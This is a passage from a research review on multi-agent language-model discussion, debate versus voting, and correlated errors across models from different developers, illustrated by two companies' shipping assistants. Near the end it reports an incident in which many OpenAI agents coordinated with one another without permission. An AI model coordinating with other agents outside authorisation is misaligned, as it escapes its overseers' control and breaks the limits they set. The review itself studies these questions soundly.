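The controlled groups could beat agents that had all the facts because those agents read everything at once and answered alone. Models can overlook a fact in a long prompt that they would notice if another agent raised it as an objection. On a second set of tasks, about planning group travel, 12 models averaged 50% after taking turns and 37% when given all the facts without discussion.

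The prompts may explain part of the controller's success. They label which facts every agent can see and which only the agent receiving the prompt can see, whereas HiddenBench leaves agents to discover which facts are shared. Babu and colleagues reproduced the turn-taking scores using HiddenBench's procedure. If the turn-taking groups did not get the same labels, the comparison measures the effect of the labels as well as the controller.

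The paper's main theoretical result concerns a test of the controller's requests. Before a request takes effect, the system generates the message each available request would produce and scores the resulting discussion. If the controller's choice scores below the best one by more than a threshold learned from earlier discussions, the system replaces it. Under suitable assumptions, the controller's choice passes in any given round with at least a preset probability. This guarantee is about the score after one more message and does not ensure that the group's answer is correct. The averages above come from runs without this test, so the gains do not depend on it.

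The researchers removed each request in turn to find out which ones mattered. Accuracy fell by an average of 4.6 percentage points without the request for evidence from the quietest agent, and by 3.8 points without the request for new facts. Removing the challenge to the leading answer lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and removing the request to explain a disagreement made no difference on average. These effects are small, since the largest is three tasks out of 65, but they fit HiddenBench's finding that groups fail mainly because their members don't share what they know.

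*Consilience* also tested groups of separately trained models. One group contained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and a model from Mistral. The four models rotated through the four positions, so that each received different private facts. Under the fixed rules, the group solved 88%, 90%, 91% and 97% of the 58 four-agent tasks, for an average of 91%. Groups of four copies of one of these models averaged 94%. The difference is about one task, so mixing developers lowered performance very little here.

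That comparison is among the closest in this literature to testing whether separate training prevents agreement, but all of these groups had a controller. No mixed groups simply took turns, so the experiment does not show how they would do without one. The controller also sees every agent's probabilities throughout, so two companies with competing interests would have to find someone they both trusted to run it.

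### Debate and voting

When agents all have the same evidence, discussion may add much less. In *multi-agent debate*, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own for a few rounds before voting. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared this with voting immediately. Its main experiments used five copies of one model on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medical questions and common-sense reasoning.

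| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Immediate vote | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

These are averages for debates in which every agent sees all the answers. Other arrangements did not beat the immediate vote on average either. Qwen's result depends heavily on arithmetic, where an immediate vote scored 99% and a vote after two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, Qwen averaged 73.2% with an immediate vote and 73.4% after two rounds. With arithmetic excluded, Llama still did about two points better with an immediate vote.

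Choi, Zhu and Li explain this with a simple model of an agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent keeps a tally of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. In each round, it adds one to the matching count for every answer it sees, including its own. If five agents all start this way, they see three right answers and two wrong ones on average, which takes the tally to 9 and 6. The probability of a right answer is still 60%. In a particular debate, they may see four right answers or only two, but the average probability over many debates stays at 60%.

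The proof relies on symmetry. The agents start with the same beliefs and see the same answers, and every answer counts equally. A *martingale* is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value.

Voting improves on the individual answers. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. With the tallies above, a vote after one round of debate would be right slightly less often, about 67.5% of the time. A misleading first round moves all five agents in the same direction, so their later errors are no longer independent.

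The unpredictable estimates in Aaronson's proof also form a martingale, but someone who knew the right answer would expect them to move toward it on average. Even that person would expect no movement in Choi, Zhu and Li's model, because the answers that the agents treat as new evidence are only repeated samples of a belief they all already hold.

Choi and colleagues' result therefore does not apply to the carrier and the factory, whose assistants have read different files. In such cases, a group's vote can be less accurate than a single agent. In the *Consilience* experiments on HiddenBench, individual agents were right about 14% of the time before discussion, but the groups' votes were right only 8% of the time. The shared facts pushed most agents toward the same wrong answer, and voting made that error more common. Even unguided discussion did much better than an immediate vote, reaching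 29%.

### Adding confidence and diversity

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept the martingale result and change two of the conditions it depends on. Their agents are also copies of one model, so any diversity among them comes from random sampling.

The first change is to sample more than five initial answers for five agents, then pick a set with as many different answers as possible. This makes it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right answer. The agents' beliefs still follow a martingale afterward, but the debate may begin from a better position.

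The proof that choosing varied starting answers helps assumes that a debate is at least as likely to succeed when it starts with more distinct answers, which may not always be true. Suppose six of ten sampled answers are A, two are B, one is C and one is D. A set of five chosen for variety includes all four answers and one repeat, so the share for A falls from 60% to at most 40%. If A is right, this selection removes the majority that voting relies on. Choosing for variety should help most on hard questions, where the most common answer is often wrong. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues find that debate works better on harder benchmarks, where the first answers are naturally more diverse.

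In the second change, each agent adds a confidence score from 0 to 10 to its answer, and the others give more weight to confident answers. In the earlier example, suppose that right answers count twice as much as wrong ones because the agents giving them are more confident. Three right answers then add 6 to the tally and two wrong ones add 2, bringing it to 12 to 6. The probability of a right answer rises from 60% to 67%, and it will tend to keep rising.

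This works only if models are more confident when they are right, and language models are often confident when they are wrong. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues therefore train the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good outputs. One reward is highest on average when the model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right. Another rewards correct answers after the model has read its partners' answers and scores, so it learns how much to trust them. They report that these methods together beat ordinary debate and an immediate vote on six benchmarks.

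These results are consistent with *Debate or Vote*, which found that debate improves when correct answers have more influence than wrong ones. They also show that a short extra signal can carry useful information even between copies of a model that have the same evidence, because a copy may have better grounds for one sampled answer than for another.

Zhu and colleagues teach one model both to express confidence and to interpret the confidence of its own copies, which makes the method difficult to apply to separately trained models. Another developer's model may give an 8 to answers that are right only half the time. The two models would need to train together, or to build up a record of how often the answers given each score were right. Conversation calibration depends on the same kind of record.

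### The number of messages

These exchanges are much shorter than the worst-case limits in the proofs, although they also offer no guarantee of agreement.

| Exchange | Number of messages |
|---|---|
| Maze conversation between two agents | Usually 20–40 |
| HiddenBench's short protocol with four agents | 8 with facts and objections, then 4 summaries |
| *Consilience* with Qwen3-8B | 3–10 on average |
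| Debate among five agents | 15 answers with two rounds, 30 with five |
| Immediate vote among five agents | 5 answers, which no other agent reads |

The median maze message had fewer than 100 tokens, so a typical conversation used at most a few thousand. Few failures came from running out of turns. The weaker models usually failed because they told each other too little, even though they had room to say more.

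*Consilience* reports results from 400 trials in which the system chose at random among the requests that passed its test. The two controllers that averaged about ten messages were right 83% of the time. The fixed rules stopped after about three messages on average, which left out useful evidence, and were right 65% of the time.

A count of public messages can also leave out most of the computation. With four agents and four possible requests, testing the requests in *Consilience* takes four trial messages and 16 sets of probabilities for each message the group keeps. A company that pays for every token its model produces would pay for this testing even though it doesn't appear in the transcript.

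In HiddenBench's most accurate method, each agent discloses everything it knows in its first message, and the discussion then continues. The carrier and the factory cannot use this method without sharing their files with each other. The short protocol requires only one or two facts at a time, which makes confidentiality easier to maintain, but each company would still have to decide which facts its assistant may reveal.

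## Observations of released models and deployed agents

The carrier and the factory bought their assistants from different developers, but the two assistants may not judge independently, because developers train their models on much of the same internet text. If two models make the same error, checking one against the other won't reveal it. Researchers can look for such overlap by giving many released models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers.

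### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. The average was 42% on the first leaderboard, compared with 13% for models choosing among the wrong options at random, and 60% on the second, compared with 33%.

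Models from the same company shared somewhat more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed. One Google model and one model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. A buyer who chooses models from two developers may therefore get less variety than expected.

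Models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, though, because test writers pick tempting wrong options. People working separately would often choose the same ones. The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, in a benchmark of about 12,000, that all 37 of its models missed. On one question, all 37 gave the same answer, and on six others 36 did. In at least some of these cases, the test was at fault.

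Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA that adjusts for accuracy, since two good models agree often just by being right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of ten-option questions correctly. If they erred independently and chose wrong options at random, both would be right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on about 0.4%, so they would agree on about 64.4% by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is about 0.3. The full measure uses the probability a model gives to every option, not just its top choice.

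The researchers calculated CAPA for 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. CAPA rose clearly with accuracy. Models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

The choice of baseline matters even more for open-ended writing. Jiang and others (2025) described an "Artificial Hivemind" of near-identical answers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute that paper's evidence. They found that even answers expressing different ideas passed its similarity threshold 20% to 32% of the time, because they responded to the same prompt. The answers in the earlier paper passed it two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't explain all of the similarity. When 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wrote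 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Nobody collected human answers to the same prompts, so it is unclear how unusual that is.

### Agreement that comes easily

Suppose two assistants answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether customs will hold a shipment, and each is right 80% of the time. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if one assistant's mistakes do not help predict the other's, and 1 if they always make mistakes on the same questions.

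| ρ | Questions on which they agree | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 82% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |

As ρ rises, the assistants agree more often and their agreement becomes weaker evidence. Someone who measured only the rate of agreement would mistake this for better cooperation. When ρ is 0.5, both assistants are wrong on 12% of questions, three times as many as if their errors were independent. Conversation is unlikely to correct these errors because the assistants start with the same answer and have no disagreement to discuss.

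Shared errors may also mean that models trained apart have similar priors, which would help them reach agreement even where those priors are wrong.

When real models agree unanimously, their agreement can be much weaker evidence that they are right than agreement among independent judges would be. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judge whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. People were divided over many of the pairs, so some of the models' errors are defensible readings, but the gap is very large.

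In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified pupils' mistakes in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring. Agreement between each pair of models was between 0.76 and 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models' agreement with the answers that human raters had settled on was only 0.52 to 0.60.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that how consistently a model gave the same answer to a question only weakly predicted whether that answer was correct. The most consistent model in the study gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts on most of the graduate-level science questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

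### The effective number of models

Suppose ten models estimate the same quantity, their errors vary by the same amount, and each pair has an error correlation of 0.5. Half of each model's error variance is then common to all ten, and the other half is its own. Averaging the ten estimates cuts the separate half to a tenth but leaves the common half untouched. The average has 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 times the variance of a single model. Independent models would reach that level with 1/0.55, or about 1.8, models. In general, n models count as

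n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, which is 2 in the example, so a thousand such models would barely improve on ten.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula describes the variance of the models' average error only when their error variances are equal. The formula also leaves out any bias that is the same in every case, because a correlation measures only how errors vary around their average. If ten models all put every probability 0.1 too high, their average would also be 0.1 too high.

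Estimating a number comes closest to the two assistants' task, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on such estimates. The errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.91 when both came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. Thirty answers from one model therefore count as 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models count as 1.65. In the study's three other data sets, the correlation between different models' errors ranged from 0.37 to 0.60.

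*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports lower figures for ten openly available models that judged which of two responses was better. Errors from two versions of one model that differed only in their random training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of easier questions, the average correlation was 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different developers. On harder questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

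| Task | Source | Models or answers | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough numerical estimates | *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| Easier test questions | Chen | 15 | 0.46 | 2.0 |
| Judging pairs of sentences | Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Harder test questions | Chen | 15 | 0.38 | 2.4 |
| Choosing the better response | *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

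Using separately developed models reduces shared error in all three studies that make the comparison, but none of these groups of models is equivalent to even four independent judges. An average can hide large differences between pairs. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), eight models had an average correlation of 0.90 across 62 tasks, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. The carrier and the factory would have to measure the correlation between the two models they use.

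### Failing together and agreeing on the same error

Chen shows that pairwise correlations don't determine how often a whole group fails at once. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and any two of them err independently, so every pair has a correlation of 0. If all three are independent, they fail together in an eighth of cases. If the third model is wrong exactly when only one of the first two is wrong, they never all fail. If it is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, they all fail in a quarter of cases.

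In a larger test of 67 models from 21 developers, all the models failed on the same 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2%. Statistical models based on the pairwise correlations predicted that they would all fail on between 2% and 3%. Question format also had a large effect. At least one model chose the right option on each of 79 graduate science questions, but when Chen removed the options and asked for a written answer, all the models failed on ten of them.

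Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, makes the best case for trusting agreement between models from different developers. Liu had models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Anthropic and Moonshot AI solve each problem once without seeing one another's work, then used the majority answer to choose among 12 solutions written by the Alibaba model. On 30 competition maths problems, this method picked a correct solution 57% of the time, compared with 37% for a majority vote among the 12 solutions. All four models gave the same wrong answer on none of these problems, 3% of graduate science questions and 14% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test.

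These results are compatible with Chen's, because Chen counts cases in which every model is wrong, while Liu counts cases in which every model gives the same wrong answer. A maths problem has countless wrong answers, so models that all get it wrong will usually disagree, and their disagreement is a sign of error. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, and a yes-or-no question, such as whether a shipment will be late, has just one, so two assistants that both get that question wrong will always agree.

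The exact rates in both studies are doubtful. Chen's best model scored 84% on a maths benchmark and 85% on a science benchmark, while Liu's panel scored 96% and 37% on the same two. Chen used only part of each benchmark, but that is unlikely to explain such large gaps. Faulty grading or limits on answer length may have produced some of the shared failures.

### Probabilities from different developers

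Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three work like a single oracle with some noise.

That figure is hard to interpret because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1, so the same outcome enters both forecasters' errors. Suppose two models predict fair coin tosses, and each reports 0.5 plus its own independent random noise of about 0.1. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.96 only because neither model can predict the toss.

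The direction of the errors is clearer evidence of shared misjudgment. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts would not remove this bias. Metaculus users' combined forecast had about half the models' squared error, so unpredictability alone does not explain the models' errors. The users may have had news that the models lacked, since the models were given only each question and its background.

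*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared models' forecasts directly. On 113 questions about events in 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities when working from research gathered in advance. Grok 4 and a specially trained version of one of OpenAI's open models differed more from the rest.

The researchers then tried every permitted way of combining five forecasts from these models. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, leaving Grok 4 out of the best combination lowered the score by 1.7 points. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because another model could take its place. These are small differences from one set of questions, and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

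An identity from the theory of averaging explains why a different forecast can be worth more than another good one:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average.

If the two assistants report probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5 that the shipment will be late, and it is late, their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.25, which average 0.445. The average of their reports, 0.35, has a squared error of 0.4225, which is lower by 0.0225. This difference is the square of 0.15, the distance of each report from the average. If both had reported the same number, averaging would not have reduced the error.

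In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), researchers asked models directly for priors to use in statistical analyses of small data sets. The errors in Claude Opus 4.7's priors correlated at 0.96 and 0.97 with those of two Gemini models. Some of this correlation came from a single shared tendency, related to the difference between a factor's effect alone and its effect with other factors held fixed. When the researchers removed this tendency, the correlations fell on the real data sets but persisted in a randomized test. The evidence is limited because the comparison covered only 34 quantities, but it suggests that models trained by rival companies can start from similar priors and make similar errors.

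These studies all gave every model the same question and usually the same evidence. The two shipping assistants read different files, so exchanging messages can correct some of their errors. But it can't correct an error that both acquired in training, such as the belief that a certain missing form never delays a ship.

### What agent protocols carry

Only outcomes can reveal an error that both assistants share, so it matters whether the systems that connect agents track outcomes. Developers have published several standards for such connections. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced in 2024, lets an AI application use outside tools and data sources. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, lets agents work with one another. Under A2A, an agent publishes a "card" that describes its skills and how to reach it, and other agents can send it tasks, messages and files.

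These standards cover how software finds a service, formats a request and returns a result. As first released, neither defined a field for the probability of an event, a record of past forecasts or a test of calibration. The carrier's assistant could write "0.2" in an A2A message, but the protocol would not specify which event the number referred to, or how often shipments had been late after earlier reports of 0.2.

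Davidson and colleagues doubt that any fixed protocol will be enough, because nobody can foresee every situation or force other parties' agents to comply. Compliance is easier to enforce between two companies with a contract. They could require each report to define the event and state the deadline and model version, and both companies could log outcomes.

Such a log takes time to become useful. If shipments are late 20% of the time after a report of 0.2, the companies need about 250 such reports to confirm that rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Conversation calibration also requires sorting the reports by the other assistant's last message. With ten bands for each assistant, there are up to 100 groups, so a full check could take tens of thousands of shipments.

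Asking a third model to check the assistants would be faster but less reliable. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled themselves, even after accounting for accuracy.

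### The missing field evidence

The studies of shared errors examine released models, but each model answers alone. In laboratory experiments, Davidson and colleagues had models from different developers talk to each other, but only about mazes. Neither kind of study follows agents that separate organizations run for their own purposes, with confidential files, real money at stake and outcomes that someone later checks.

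METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that many OpenAI agents had coordinated with one another without permission that July. The incident is evidence that agents can organize themselves outside a laboratory study of cooperation. It provides little evidence about separately trained systems, because all the agents came from one developer, and agents with similar training may interpret messages similarly and make similar choices even without messages. We would need a comparable case with agents from different companies to learn whether another company's agent would have understood the others and gone along with them.

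Kim and colleagues simulated how shared judgment among models could affect a job market. They had models rate real résumés for real job descriptions, then assumed that each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of the rejected applicants were probably a poor fit for the job, and good judges would also agree to reject them, so the simulation does not show how many people were rejected because of shared mistakes.

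A field trial with the carrier and the factory would have to record each assistant's estimate before the first message, the messages, the final estimates, what the companies did and whether the shipment was late. The first estimates are essential because two assistants that are each right 80% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.5, already agree on 84% of yes-or-no questions before they communicate. If researchers found 84% agreement afterward and didn't have the first estimates, they could not tell whether the conversation had any effect.

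The trial would also need comparison groups, with some shipments assigned to pairs that exchange no messages and others to pairs of copies of one model, to separate the effect of talking from the effect of mixing developers. For a sample of past shipments, an auditor trusted by both sides could give one model both files and see how much better it did. To find out whether agreement helps them cooperate, the companies would have to compare not only forecasts but also costs and how often each company did what its assistant had promised.
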